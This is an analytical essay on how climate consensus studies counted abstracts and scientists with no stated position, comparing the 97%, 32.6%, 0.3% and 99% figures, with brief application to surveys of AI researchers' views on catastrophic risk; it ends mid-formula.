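# How climate consensus studies counted papers and scientists with no stated position, and what that implies for counts of AI researchers on catastrophic risk

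## What a count of expert agreement consists of

A consensus study tries to measure how widely the experts in a field accept some claim. Researchers usually either survey the experts or read a large number of published papers and sort them by the position each one takes. The best-known examples concern global warming. According to the *Consensus Handbook*, a guide to this research, the historian of science Naomi Oreskes made the first such count in 2004, and many others have followed. More recently, researchers have begun to count opinions about existential risk from AI, meaning the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future.

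Most climate papers do not mention what is causing global warming, and most AI researchers have never stated a view on catastrophic risk. Anyone counting agreement has to decide how to treat these papers and researchers, and that decision can change the result a lot.

The same set of climate papers has produced very different figures for agreement. For *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature*, Cook and colleagues (2013) gathered the abstracts (short summaries) of 11,944 scientific articles from 1991 to 2011, and volunteers sorted them by their position on human-caused warming. Among the abstracts that stated a position, 97.1% endorsed the claim that humans are causing warming. Among all the abstracts, 32.6% did. Legates, Soon and colleagues (2015), in *Climate Consensus and 'Misinformation'*, used the same data and reported agreement of 0.3%.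 All three figures are arithmetically correct, but they differ in what was counted as agreement and what that count was divided by.

### Why anyone counts experts

People who cannot assess the evidence on warming themselves have to rely on people who can, and one or two experts are a poor guide to what the rest think. A television debate between a climate scientist and a dissenter looks like an even split whatever the real proportions are. Counts are meant to supply those proportions. Cook and colleagues cite a 2012 poll in which 57% of the US public either disagreed or were unaware that scientists agree on human-caused warming, and they argue that this misperception weakens the public support that policy needs. As a possible contributor to the misperception, they cite a 1991 campaign on which the Western Fuels Association spent $510,000 to recast global warming as theory instead of fact.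 Researchers outside climate science give similar reasons for counting. Peter Vickers, a philosopher of science at Durham University, wants to survey the world's scientists regularly. Durham University's *Professor Peter Vickers uncovers new method to measure global scientific consensus* lists public awareness, policy and trust in scientific decisions among the things that timely figures could improve.

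Legates and colleagues object to the assumption that one can find scientific truth by measuring consensus among experts. The objection is fair as a point of logic, since agreement does not make a claim true. But non-experts can rarely do the physics themselves, and for them the opinion of people who have done it is real evidence. The strength of this evidence depends on whether those experts have looked into the question, so the meaning of an expert's silence matters a great deal.

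People now make the same appeal to experts in public arguments about AI. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, in support of a colleague who had just resigned in protest. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* describes the alarm that followed. Within days, growing numbers of US lawmakers were calling for new rules (BNN Bloomberg, *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn*, 2026). A petition titled *AI Insiders Put the Odds of Human Extinction at 10 Percent* (Care2, 2026), which drew more than 29,000 signatures, presented the estimates of a few people as the estimate of a group. By November the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, had opened a statement, *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race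 to recursive self-improvement* (2026), with the words "Experts agree that".

A team at University College London drew the opposite conclusion about the same profession after asking over 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI. The team's write-up for Responsible AI UK is headlined "Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not".

### The parts of a count

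Behind any percentage of this kind lie five choices: the proposition, the group that counts as expert, the unit, the categories and the denominator.

The proposition is the exact statement that experts agree or disagree with. Differences in the proposition explain much of the gap between 97% and 0.3%. Cook and colleagues counted an abstract as endorsing human-caused warming even if the endorsement was only implicit, meaning that its authors took the claim for granted without stating it, as in an abstract on storing carbon in soil to limit climate change. Legates and colleagues required a stricter claim, that humans have caused most of the warming since 1950. Almost no abstracts give a number for the human share. One of Cook's co-authors, writing on Skeptical Science, the website whose contributors had rated the abstracts, complained that the critics had ignored 98% of the endorsing papers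 and then compared the remainder with the full sample. It is reasonable to ask about the stricter claim, but an abstract without a percentage doesn't show whether its authors would accept "most".

Vickers learned how much wording matters from a trial question about the colour of grass, on which he had expected a consensus. According to Coda Story, some colleagues replied that colour is a property of objects, others that there is only light of a certain wavelength, and the data were nearly worthless. The survey that followed, reported in *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion* (Vickers, Adamo and colleagues, 2024), used a much more precise statement, that science has put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19. Talk about AI risk has mostly been worded loosely, more like the grass question. Researchers trade figures for "p(doom)", the probability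 of an AI catastrophe, but according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, some of them mean literal extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society, so two people who both answer 10% may be estimating different things.

The group is everyone whose opinion is supposed to matter. Studies of papers usually define it with a search phrase. Cook and colleagues searched for "global warming" and "global climate change"; they note that "climate change" would have produced 43,548 papers over the same years and "climate" 128,440. A broad search can include irrelevant papers. A hostile essay, *Climate consensus research is the worst, most invalid research ever published*, points out that Lynas and colleagues (2021), in a later count of the climate literature, included a paper on solvents for revealing fingerprints because its abstract mentioned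 global warming. The group is at least as hard to define for AI. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers questioned in a survey favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development. What that figure means depends on whether the organisers questioned safety specialists or everyone who publishes on machine learning.

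The same hostile essay contains a more basic objection, that a consensus is made up of people, not articles. Counting papers does have advantages, because they are on record and the count doesn't depend on anyone agreeing to take part. But a scientist who publishes twenty papers counts twenty times, and scientists seldom write papers to register an opinion. Cook and colleagues calculated agreement both ways, and counting authors instead of abstracts raised it from 97.1% to 98.4%. A rise is to be expected, since endorsing abstracts had 3.4 authors on average and rejecting abstracts had 2.0. The choice of unit made little difference in that data set, but it could make a large difference in AI, where a researcher may write hundreds of pages on model design and none on extinction.

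A count sorts answers into categories. Cook's raters used a seven-level scale from explicit endorsement to explicit rejection, while Vickers and colleagues used the standard five-point survey scale, from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Researchers who use a five-point scale must decide whether mild agreement counts as part of the consensus. The midpoint is harder to interpret, because some people choose it after weighing the evidence and finding it balanced, and others choose it to finish the survey sooner.

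The last component is the denominator, the number by which the count is divided. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI research if that proves necessary. That is a large number of signatures, but it is only the numerator. To calculate what share of such employees agree, one would need to know how many could have signed and how to treat those who did not.

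### Five kinds of silence

A paper or person with nothing on record about the proposition has *no position*. The label covers several quite different situations.

Researchers often state no position in a paper because its topic gives them no reason to. Cook and colleagues quote an abstract about estimating the thickness of polar ice automatically from airborne radar. Its authors may well have firm opinions about why the planet is warming, but a paper on processing radar data is an odd place to put them. Similarly, a paper on making image recognition faster is an odd place for researchers to discuss any fears they have about AI.

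Other people have never considered the question. An engineer who has spent ten years improving product recommendations for an online shop, for example, may never have wondered whether AI could end humanity. Such people are probably not rare, since Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many of the AI experts surveyed did not know basic ideas in AI safety. A survey can easily hide this silence, because the engineer will probably answer if asked. That answer is an *unexamined opinion*, meaning one from someone who had given the matter little or no thought beforehand, and it looks like any other answer in a table of results.

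People may also have a view and withhold it. An employee of an AI company who privately thinks the danger is serious may worry about their career, and a colleague who thinks the subject is nonsense may want to avoid an argument. Withholding can therefore hide agreement or disagreement, and the two may not cancel out. Cook and colleagues raise the milder possibility that professional reticence keeps climate scientists from stating their conclusions plainly.

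Some people who are invited to take a survey never reply, which survey researchers call *unit non-response*. Vickers and colleagues invited 20,085 scientists to a survey designed to take ten seconds, and only 6,807, about a third, answered, even though the question was uncontroversial. Usually nobody learns why people didn't reply, but Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, is an exception. The research group AI Impacts asked him and about 20,000 other researchers to take a survey that included the probability of human extinction from AI. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts that Dietterich read the questions and declined because too many of them took the perspective of people already worried about existential risk. One case cannot show how common that reaction is, but it shows that someone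 who doesn't reply can still have a definite opinion about the subject.

Finally, a person may take the survey and answer "don't know" to the question. A climate scientist who studies glaciers might do this when asked what fraction of recent warming is due to soot. This answer gives the analyst more information than a blank does. When a respondent skips the question but answers the others, which is called *item non-response*, the analyst has to guess whether the respondent didn't know the answer, was irritated by the question or missed it on the screen.

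None of these is the same as stating that the question is undecided. Cook and colleagues give the example of an abstract that describes the extent of human-induced warming as "inconclusive". That is a position, and it conflicts with the claim that the matter is settled. Papers and people that say this are *uncertain*, and they should be counted among those that stated a position. This category is hardest to separate from "don't know", because "nobody knows yet" is a claim about the evidence while "I don't know" is only about the speaker. People do not always keep the two apart, and some give an estimate but also say that such estimates are guesses. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, has put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% to 20%, but he also told CNN, as quoted by Axios, that anybody who estimates such probabilities is making a wild guess.

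### Three rules for counting the silent

From the outside, most of these silences look alike. An AI company employee whose name is missing from *Pacing the Frontier* may never have heard of it, may have no opinion, may agree and prefer not to be seen agreeing, or may think it a terrible idea. Analysts seldom have the means to find out, so in practice they apply a single rule to everyone with no position. Three are in use:

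- Under the *position-only rule*, the analyst leaves out those with no position and reports agreement among the rest, as Cook and colleagues did to arrive at 97%.
- Under the *whole-group rule*, the analyst divides those who agree by everyone, so that silence lowers the figure; this is where "about a third" comes from.
- Under the *no-objection rule*, the analyst counts everyone who does not reject the claim as agreeing, so that silence raises the figure, an approach that Lynas and colleagues followed when they searched the recent climate literature for sceptical papers.

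## How climate papers with no stated position were rated

Someone has to decide which papers have no position before an analyst can apply any of these rules. Naomi Oreskes and Cook's team made that decision differently for almost the same papers. Oreskes found that 75% of them accepted human-caused warming, while Cook's team found that 28% did.

Oreskes's 2004 count covered 928 abstracts from 1993 to 2003, none of which rejected the claim. Cook and colleagues searched the same years for the same phrase, "global climate change", and got 932 papers. They discarded 38 and found no rejections among the remaining 894, but they rated 72% of these abstracts as taking no position.

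The difference comes from how the papers were rated. Oreskes sorted them largely by topic, and later broke down the 75% in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change*. About half of all the papers were about the impacts of climate change, another 5% proposed ways to limit it (mitigation), and only about 20% explicitly endorsed the claim. Oreskes took the papers on impacts and mitigation to accept human causation, and treated the remaining quarter, on research methods and past climates, as neutral. Cook's raters instead looked in each abstract for words about the cause of warming. Oreskes would count an abstract on how warmer springs affect nesting birds as acceptance, but Cook's raters would rate it as having no position unless it also mentioned something like greenhouse gases.

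Oreskes argued that people who study the impacts of climate change evidently accept that it is real. That is plausible, but someone can accept that the climate is changing without accepting that humans are the cause. Oreskes conceded that natural variability could have caused some of the impacts, and that some of these authors might privately think so, but pointed out that none of them argued it. Oreskes in effect used the no-objection rule for papers on impacts and mitigation.

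Benny Peiser challenged the finding of no rejections, saying that several abstracts from the same database and years rejected or doubted the claim. According to Skeptical Science, which is Cook's own site and hardly neutral, the papers critics cited either endorsed the claim or were reviews without new findings, and Peiser withdrew the criticism.

Schulte (2008) continued the count with 539 abstracts from January 2004 to mid-February 2007, and reported 45% endorsement and 6% rejection. Cook and colleagues had 529 papers for nearly the same period. They suggested that Schulte found more of both because their own method was stricter and rated more abstracts as having no position. This may explain the difference in implicit cases, but a stricter method should still count explicit rejections, and Schulte found six where Cook's team found none.

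### The seven levels

In March 2012 Cook and colleagues ran their full search in the Web of Science, a database of journal papers, and updated the search in May. It returned 12,465 papers. They removed 186 that were not peer-reviewed, 288 unrelated to climate and 47 without an abstract, which left 11,944.

Twenty-four volunteers then rated the abstracts, though half of them did 97% of the ratings, averaging more than 1,900 each. A web system picked abstracts at random and showed only the title and text, hiding the authors, journal and date so that a well-known name could not easily sway a rater. Two people rated each abstract separately without knowing who the other was. They each chose a topic, such as impacts, mitigation, methods or past climate, and one of seven levels of endorsement. The researchers later divided the fourth level in two.

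| Level | What the abstract does | Abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | States that humans are the main cause of recent warming | 64 |
| 2 | States that humans are causing warming, without saying how much | 922 |
| 3 | Implies that humans are causing warming | 2,910 |
| 4a | Does not mention the cause (no position) | 7,930 |
| 4b | States that the human role is undecided (uncertain) | 40 (estimate) |
| 5 | Implies that the human role is minimal | 54 |
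| 6 | Rejects or plays down the human role, without saying how much | 15 |
| 7 | States that humans cause less than half of the warming | 9 |

The published article merged levels 1 to 3 into a single group of 3,896 endorsements and levels 5 to 7 into 78 rejections. Readers who wanted the count for each level had to work it out from the article's data file. Mark Bahner, an engineer who commented on the economics blog Econlib, did this with a spreadsheet. *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the literature*, by the economist Richard Tol (2014), has a table of the same data by level and topic. *Reply to 'Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming'*, by Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2014), also gives the counts. All three sources have the same numbers for every level except the fourth, which Bahner and Tol report as a single group of 7,970. The levels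 add up to 11,944.

Unlike the rest, the figure of 40 uncertain papers is an estimate from a sample. The raters had only one middle level, labelled "Neutral" in the public version of the rating tool (introduced in Cook 2013, *Measure the climate consensus yourself with our Interactive Rating System*). After the rating was finished, the team reread a random 1,000 of the 7,970 abstracts at that level, looking for any that called the cause of warming undecided. Tol reports that they found five, or 0.5%, and 0.5% of 7,970 is about 40.

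Nobody has identified the other 35 papers. The estimate also rests on only five papers found in the sample, so the usual 95% margin puts the true number anywhere from about 13 to about 93. Across that range, the reported consensus would stay between roughly 96% and 98%. A conference poster with the same title as the article, *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature*, has no uncertain group and gives 98.2%. Tol complained that the team had published no protocol in advance, so outsiders could not tell whether the extra reading was an afterthought. It may well have been one, but it lowered the reported consensus.

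### Implicit endorsement or no position

Three quarters of the endorsements are at level 3, so the total depends heavily on where the raters drew the line between implying a human cause and not mentioning one. In *Skeptical Science Study Finds 97% Consensus on Human-Caused Global Warming*, dana1981 and Cook (2013) give the example of a study that assumes warming will continue for the foreseeable future. They thought one could easily call this an implicit endorsement, since there is little reason to expect indefinite warming unless humans are causing it, but they rated such abstracts as no position unless the text contained some language about the cause.

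An abstract about a beetle might begin, "As the climate warms, this species will move north." Another abstract about the same beetle might begin, "As greenhouse gas emissions warm the climate, this species will move north." Under the rule, the first has no position and the second is an implicit endorsement, although the same entomologist could have written either without thinking about the difference.

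Real abstracts can be hard to rate because their wording is ambiguous. Cook and colleagues illustrate the impacts category with an abstract in which global climate change "together with increasing direct impacts of human activities, such as fisheries" affects marine predators. The word "direct" might suggest that climate change is an indirect human impact, or the phrase might just list two separate pressures on the animals. A reader using the public rating tool tried to rate a study of water recirculation in fish farms, which listed "global warming potential" among the environmental effects. The reader couldn't tell whether this referred to greenhouse gases from powering the pumps or to something else, such as a change in how much sunlight the water reflects.

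The boundary between no position and rejection is no clearer. In the sample sentence for level 6, explicit rejection, the temperature record gives "little support for the catastrophic view of the greenhouse effect". Someone could write that and still believe that humans are causing moderate warming.

Tol objected that implicit endorsements may exist only in the mind of the reader. Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2014), in *24 Critical Errors in Tol (2014)*, answered that the ratings followed written criteria and were based on the text of each abstract. That is a fair answer to the charge that the raters made endorsements up, but written criteria can't settle what an author meant by an ambiguous sentence.

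### How often the raters disagreed

Each abstract had two raters, who initially chose different levels in 33% of cases. They could then see each other's ratings, still anonymously, and defend or change their own, which reduced disagreement to 16%. A third person decided the remaining cases, roughly 1,900 abstracts.

Chance could account for much of the agreement on 67% of abstracts, because two thirds of all the abstracts ended up at the same level. Two people assigning levels at random in the final proportions would have agreed about 51% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that corrects for chance, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The article does not report kappa, but a rough calculation from the published figures gives about 0.3 for the initial ratings.

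Low agreement between raters matters less if the disagreements are between neighbouring levels. According to Cook and colleagues, the vast majority were between endorsement and no position, and very few involved a rejection. The later rounds mostly moved abstracts to no position. Cook and colleagues report that reconciliation removed 281 endorsements and 32 rejections, so the no-position category gained about 313 abstracts overall.

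Tol tried to estimate how many errors survived this process. If each rater picks a wrong level 18.5% of the time and the errors are random, two raters would disagree on about 33% of abstracts, as they did, and agree on the same wrong level in about 0.6%. If whoever settles a disagreement also errs 18.5% of the time, a further 6.1% of abstracts end up wrong, for a total of 6.7%. Tol then corrected this 6.7% in the direction reconciliation had tended to move ratings, which lowered the consensus from 98% to the widely quoted 91%.

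The mistake, as Cook and colleagues point out, is in the last step, where Tol applied the same pattern of corrections to every level. Most abstracts have no position, so most of the supposed errors are among them, and Tol's method turned 55% of those errors into rejections. This added 293 rejections to a data set that had 78. In the actual reconciliation, only about 2% of the no-position abstracts that changed groups became rejections, and the rest became endorsements. With this observed pattern, the consensus stays at about 97%. Tol did not identify any of the 293 papers, and it is hard to imagine where they would come from, since a rater who misreads an abstract about ice radar is most likely to see an endorsement in it.

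Tol also tested whether the ratings drifted as the work went on. The system served abstracts in random order, so the average rating should have varied only by chance. Tol calculated the average over successive runs of 500 ratings, and it fell outside the expected range in almost 24% of them, where chance would give 5%. Early ratings leaned more towards endorsement than later ones. Cook and colleagues replied that an average of the labels 1 to 7 has little meaning, and that the share of endorsements among abstracts with a position showed no such drift. They added that changes in the share of no-position ratings explained 90% of the variation in Tol's average.

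They offered this as reassurance, and it is reassuring about the 97% figure. But it also suggests that the raters' idea of what counted as no position shifted as they worked. The 32.6% figure depends directly on that idea, so it is less reliable than reporting it to one decimal place implies.

### Raters who shared a view

The volunteers came from Skeptical Science, which exists to rebut climate sceptics, and Cook and colleagues were among the raters. They acknowledged that people who accept human-caused warming may be quicker to see acceptance in an abstract, but thought that caution might also push raters towards no position. The study's website, The Consensus Project, lists the safeguards: detailed written guidelines, at least two raters for each abstract and a third to resolve conflicts. These catch individual carelessness but do much less about a bias that all the raters share, because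 two people with the same leaning will tend to make the same mistake, and so may the third.

Tol also cited messages from the raters' private forum as evidence that they had not worked independently. Cook and colleagues replied that hackers had stolen the messages and that critics had quoted them out of context. They said the volunteers had discussed a few example abstracts as part of their training and had otherwise rated on their own. Cook and colleagues did write in the 2013 article that they had to clarify and amend some criteria after rating began. This is common in such work, but it means that the raters did not apply exactly the same rules to every abstract.

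Cook and colleagues also made a weaker argument in their reply. They compared the raters to interviewers and the abstracts to interviewees, and observed that an abstract, unlike a person, cannot be influenced by whoever examines it. This is true, but the worry was about the ratings, which a rater's opinions can certainly influence.

Outsiders can't test for this directly. Tol asked for data on which volunteer gave which rating, and when. Cook and colleagues declined to identify raters, who had been promised anonymity, and said they had never recorded the times. Tol raised the matter again in *Comment on ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’* (2016), noting that the study had omitted tests for systematic differences between raters. Cook and colleagues could probably have published such a test with numbers in place of the volunteers' names, although in a group of 24 some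 might still have been recognisable.

There are two checks on the volunteers' ratings. Cook invited the public to rate the same abstracts online, and a couple of readers reported complete agreement with the official levels, but they had rated only a small number and read the same website as the volunteers. The scientists who rated their own papers provide much better evidence. They reported endorsement more often than the volunteers had, whereas one would expect them to report it less often if the volunteers had been exaggerating it.

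### Papers about other subjects

Cook's search, like the later one by Lynas and colleagues, returned some papers that seem to have little to do with climate. The essay *Climate consensus research is the worst, most invalid research ever published* lists a welding paper by Volvo engineers, several papers on diarrhoea and one on cooking stoves among those that contributed to the 97%. Cook's team had removed 288 papers as unrelated to climate, but evidently a passing reference to emissions or warming could be enough to keep a paper in.

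Tol extends this objection to all papers on impacts or mitigation, which make up 9,166 of the 11,944. Heat affects wheat the same way whatever causes it, and someone who writes about carbon taxes is an expert on taxes. Tol would therefore rate all such papers as neutral or leave them out. Cook's raters gave 35% of them a position, and more than 99% of those positions were endorsements. On this view, the study measured a "vote of confidence" by the wider field in the smaller group of researchers who study causes.

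Cook and colleagues answered that people who study impacts or mitigation generally accept human causation, so if these papers had to be assigned as a block, they should all count as endorsements. They preferred to read each abstract and rate its wording. Their method is more careful than either block rule, but it does not resolve Tol's point about expertise. An economist who writes that emissions cause warming is usually repeating what climate scientists have found, so a thousand such statements show that the finding is widely accepted, not that a thousand people have checked it independently.

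Leaving these papers out does not overturn the result. Among the papers on methods and past climates, 749 endorse the claim and 58 reject it, so 93% of those with a position endorse it. Rejections are more common in this group, and 54 of the 78 in the whole study come from papers on methods. Even the methods papers are only loosely about causes, because Cook's team put any basic climate science that fitted nowhere else in that category. Despite raising objections, Tol has "no doubt" that the literature overwhelmingly supports human causation.

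With Tol's table, each rating rule can also be applied to the full set of 11,944 papers. Oreskes's rule counts every paper on impacts or mitigation that does not reject the claim as accepting it, plus any other paper that explicitly endorses it. That comes to 9,366 papers, or 78%, close to the 75% that Oreskes found in the smaller set. Cook's rule, which rates papers by their wording, gives 33%. Tol's proposal to treat all papers on impacts and mitigation as neutral leaves 6% of the set endorsing human-caused warming. The 78 rejections are at most 0.7% of the set under any of these rules.

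## How the choice of denominator changes the climate figure

Someone who accepts every rating by Cook's team still has to decide how to count the 7,930 abstracts with no stated position, which make up 66.4% of the total. The table applies each of the three rules to the same counts.

| Rule | Calculation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Position-only | 3,896 ÷ (3,896 + 78 + 40) = 3,896 ÷ 4,014 | 97.1% |
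| Whole-group | 3,896 ÷ 11,944 | 32.6% |
| No-objection | (11,944 − 78 − 40) ÷ 11,944 = 11,826 ÷ 11,944 | 99.0% |

The 40 uncertain abstracts count against agreement in every row, so only the treatment of the silent abstracts changes.

The position-only and no-objection rules are within two points of each other here, but only because there are so few objections. Suppose that out of 10,000 papers on another question, 1,000 agree, 1,000 disagree and 8,000 have no position. The position-only rule then gives 50%, the whole-group rule 10% and the no-objection rule 90%.

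### The case for each rule

*Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature* gives both of the first two figures in its abstract, but its headline figure counts only the abstracts that stated a position. Co-author Andy Skuce later explained on Skeptical Science that the scientists who wrote the other abstracts had not revealed their opinion in them, so the team did not try to guess it. Skuce accepts that the great majority of these scientists probably agree that humans are causing warming, "but not all of them".

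This is cautious, and the 97% is accurate for papers that take a position. Cook and colleagues insist that they never claimed more. But people easily forget the qualification. Even Lynas, Houlton and Perry (2021), in *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change in the peer-reviewed scientific literature*, recall the earlier result as a headline that 97% of the world's science supported the consensus. That would follow only if authors who stated no position agreed at the same rate as the others, which the abstracts cannot show.

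In the 2016 *Comment on ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’*, Tol wrote that including the papers with no position gives a consensus of 33% to 63%, according to Sou (2016) in *Settled science*, a hostile blog post that quotes the sentence. Sou could not see where the 63% came from, but it fits the ratings that authors gave their own papers. Of the 2,142 papers they rated, 64.5% took a position and 97.2% of those endorsed human-caused warming, which comes to 62.7% of all the papers they rated. The range therefore seems to come from applying the same rule to two sets of ratings, one based on abstracts and the other on full papers.

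Skeptical Science quotes Tol as putting the actual consensus "in the high nineties". He objected that Cook's results differed from those of earlier studies. A reader under Sou's post quoted him asking how anyone could call Cook's 33% and Oreskes's 75% the same finding. But most of that gap comes from the different rating methods, so it is not evidence that the two groups of authors held different opinions.

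Sou compares Tol's calculation to finding the share of Australia's rabbits that have a virus by dividing the infected ones by all the rabbits in the world. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the abstracts with no stated position came from the same search as the rest, so they are more like Australian rabbits that nobody has tested. Dividing the known infections by all of Australia's rabbits, tested or not, gives a valid minimum for the infected share, but not an estimate of the real share.

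Sou also points out that anyone who divides endorsements by all the abstracts should do the same with rejections. Of all the abstracts, 0.7% reject human-caused warming, so there are still about 50 endorsements for every rejection.

The geochemist James Powell defended the no-objection rule. In *Climate Scientists Virtually Unanimous* (2015), he reported that 4 of the 69,406 authors who published on global warming in 2013 and 2014 rejected human causation, and concluded that the consensus was above 99.99%. He later pooled five sets of papers from 1991 to 2015, including those of Oreskes and Cook, and found 31 rejections among 54,195 articles, which gives a consensus of 99.94%.

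Powell objected that the position-only rule discards most of the people whose agreement it is supposed to measure. Of the 7,930 abstracts with no stated position, 4,528 were about the impacts of warming, and Powell thought it absurd to say that we have no idea whether their authors accept it. The climate scientist James Hansen is a good example because he obviously held one opinion about the cause of warming, yet Cook's raters put 22 of his abstracts at four different levels, including six at no position. One of those six was about the eruption of Mount Pinatubo, a natural event that gave him no reason to mention human activity.

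Skuce and colleagues answered with the example of Roy Spencer, a well-known sceptic who maintains a satellite temperature record. The raters had classed one of his papers as a rejection and five others as having no position. Powell called Spencer a special case, and there may be few like him. But for both Spencer and Hansen, the abstracts that state no position reflect the topic of the paper and not the author's opinion, so the no-objection rule classifies Hansen's correctly and Spencer's incorrectly. The rule will be right most of the time if most authors who state no position agree with the consensus, but the count was meant to find out whether they do, and Skuce calls the reasoning circular.

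Powell also used a narrower definition of rejection, counting only explicit ones. Cook's data contain 24 of these (levels 6 and 7), so Powell's version of the rule gives 99.8% instead of 99.0%. It leaves out the 54 implicit rejections, more than twice as many as it counts. A fairer strict rule would count only explicit statements on both sides. Cook's data contain 986 explicit endorsements, and 986 out of 1,010 is 97.6%. Adding the 40 or so uncertain abstracts to the denominator lowers the figure to 94%.

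### How Legates and colleagues arrived at 0.3%

Legates and colleagues accepted only 41 of the 64 level 1 abstracts as saying that humans have caused most of the warming, which is 0.3% of all 11,944 abstracts.

This calculation differs from Cook's in two ways, since it uses both a stricter proposition and a larger denominator. The effects are easy to separate:

| Proposition | Divided by the 4,014 abstracts with a position | Divided by all 11,944 |
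|---|---|---|
| Humans are causing warming (3,896 abstracts) | 97.1% | 32.6% |
| Humans have caused most of the warming, stated explicitly (41 abstracts) | 1.0% | 0.3% |

Christopher Monckton, a co-author, gives both lower figures in a companion comment that Ikon London Magazine reprinted. The larger denominator reduces the result by a factor of 3, while the stricter proposition reduces it by a factor of 95. The 0.3% is therefore so low mainly because few scientists quantify the human contribution in an abstract.

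The critics had a reason to ask about "most". Cook's article introduces its subject as the consensus that human activity is "very likely causing most of the current" warming, but abstracts at levels 2 and 3 count as endorsements without indicating how much of the warming humans cause. The ratings therefore don't support reading the 97% as agreement on "most".

If the proposition changes, the position-only denominator has to change too. Keeping 4,014 as the denominator counts thousands of abstracts that give no figure as failing to agree with a claim they did not address.

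The same strictness should apply to rejections. Only nine abstracts, or 0.08% of the total, state explicitly that humans have caused less than half of the warming. With 41 abstracts endorsing the consensus and nine rejecting it, agreement is 82%.

Even this figure is questionable, because it leaves out abstracts that call the extent of human-caused warming inconclusive, and the stricter proposition is about that extent. Including the estimated 40 uncertain abstracts in the denominator lowers agreement to 46%. Given the margin of error on the estimate of 40, agreement could be anywhere from 29% to 65%.

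Few authors give a figure, and those who do are not typical of the field. Powell judged that 35 of the 64 abstracts at level 1 were mostly about modelling or the causes of warming, 25 about mitigation and only 4 about impacts, although impacts are one of the largest topics in the full set.

Agreement that humans have caused most of the warming could be anywhere from 0.3% to 99.0%, depending on whether we count abstracts with no stated position on that claim as disagreeing or agreeing. The upper figure assumes that everyone who did not reject or doubt human causation would also accept "most". The abstracts therefore cannot settle the question that Legates and colleagues asked, and 0.3% is only a lower bound.

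Cook and colleagues replied to the 0.3% figure by accusing their critics of "impossible expectation", the tactic of demanding more than the evidence could ever supply, which they describe as a mark of science denial. They also object that the calculation includes abstracts that have nothing to do with the cause of warming. The second objection is good, but the accusation of denial is less helpful, since a survey could simply ask scientists whether they accept that humans caused most of the warming. A 2013 paper by Bedford and Cook does not address the figure, because it came out before the 0.3% claim, according to the order of publication listed in Monckton's *The 0.3% "Consensus"*.

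### The 99% figure

Lynas and colleagues repeated the exercise on newer papers. They searched for articles added to the Web of Science between 2012 and November 2020, using the phrase "climate change" where Cook had used "global climate change". The search found 88,125 papers, and they rated the abstracts of a random 3,000 on Cook's scale. They excluded 282 as not climate-related, mostly social science and education papers. Of the remaining 2,718 abstracts, 845 endorsed human-caused warming, 1,869 had no position and four rejected it.

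Lynas and colleagues' main result, 99.85% (2,714 of 2,718), follows the no-objection rule. They also give the position-only figure, 99.53% (845 of 849). They do not report the whole-group figure, which is 31.1% (845 of 2,718). This is close to Cook's 32.6%, although the two teams rated abstracts somewhat differently. For example, Lynas and colleagues treated any mention of future emissions scenarios as an explicit endorsement, reasoning that such scenarios assume that emissions affect the climate.

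They preferred the no-objection rule because, like Oreskes, they thought that people who study the impacts of warming almost certainly accept that humans are causing it. They also considered implicit endorsement too subjective to rate, and thought the absence of a clear rejection was easier to check. The second reason has some merit, because if a rater moves an abstract from level 3 to no position, the whole-group figure falls and the position-only figure can shift slightly, but the no-objection figure stays the same.

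The study's 95% confidence interval around its main result, 99.62% to 99.96%, covers only the error from reading 3,000 abstracts instead of all 88,125. We can use it to estimate how many abstracts in the full set would probably contain a rejection, but not what scientists believe when their abstracts state no position. Reading every abstract would have eliminated this error, but the researchers would still have had to decide what to do with the roughly two thirds that state no position.

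To look for more sceptical papers, Lynas and colleagues wrote software to find words that were unusually common in the papers Cook's team had rated as rejections, such as "cosmic" and "rays". They scored all 88,125 papers on these words and read the 1,000 with the highest scores. Among these were 28 rejections, including one of the four already found in the random sample, which made 31 in total. They concluded that agreement could be at most about 99.96%.

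The search probably missed most of the rejections. Four rejections in a random sample of 3,000 papers suggests about 118 in the full set, and the search found 28, roughly a quarter of that. The software also picked out only one of the four in the random sample. The two estimates agree, though four is a very small sample. Even 118 rejections would be only 0.13% of the papers.

The treatment of uncertain abstracts is more questionable. Lynas and colleagues rated two of the 1,000 high-scoring abstracts uncertain and did not include them among the 28. The random sample contained no uncertain abstracts, so the 99.85% is unaffected, but under this version of the rule an author could write that the cause of warming is unknown and still count towards the consensus.

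### The lowest and highest possible agreement

Dentelski, Damari and colleagues (2023) argued in *Ninety-Nine Percent?* that these data support only a range, from 32% consensus if none of the papers with no stated position agree to 99.8% if all of them do. They described these figures as theoretical limits and thought it quite unlikely that all of those papers oppose the consensus.

Their lower limit is slightly wrong. They divided 892 endorsements by 2,718 papers, which is actually nearer to 33%. But the 892 includes 47 papers that Lynas and colleagues had rated as endorsements and then set aside as not climate-related, while the 2,718 excludes them. Excluding them from both counts gives 845 out of 2,718, or 31.1%. The published position-only figure of 99.53% confirms this, because it matches 845 out of 849, while 892 out of 896 would give 99.55%. The correction hardly changes the range,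 which becomes 31.1% to 99.85%.

The method works for any count. Let N be the total number of papers or people, A the number who agree and S the number with no position. The rest, N − A − S, either disagree or are uncertain. Then:

- lowest possible agreement = A ÷ N
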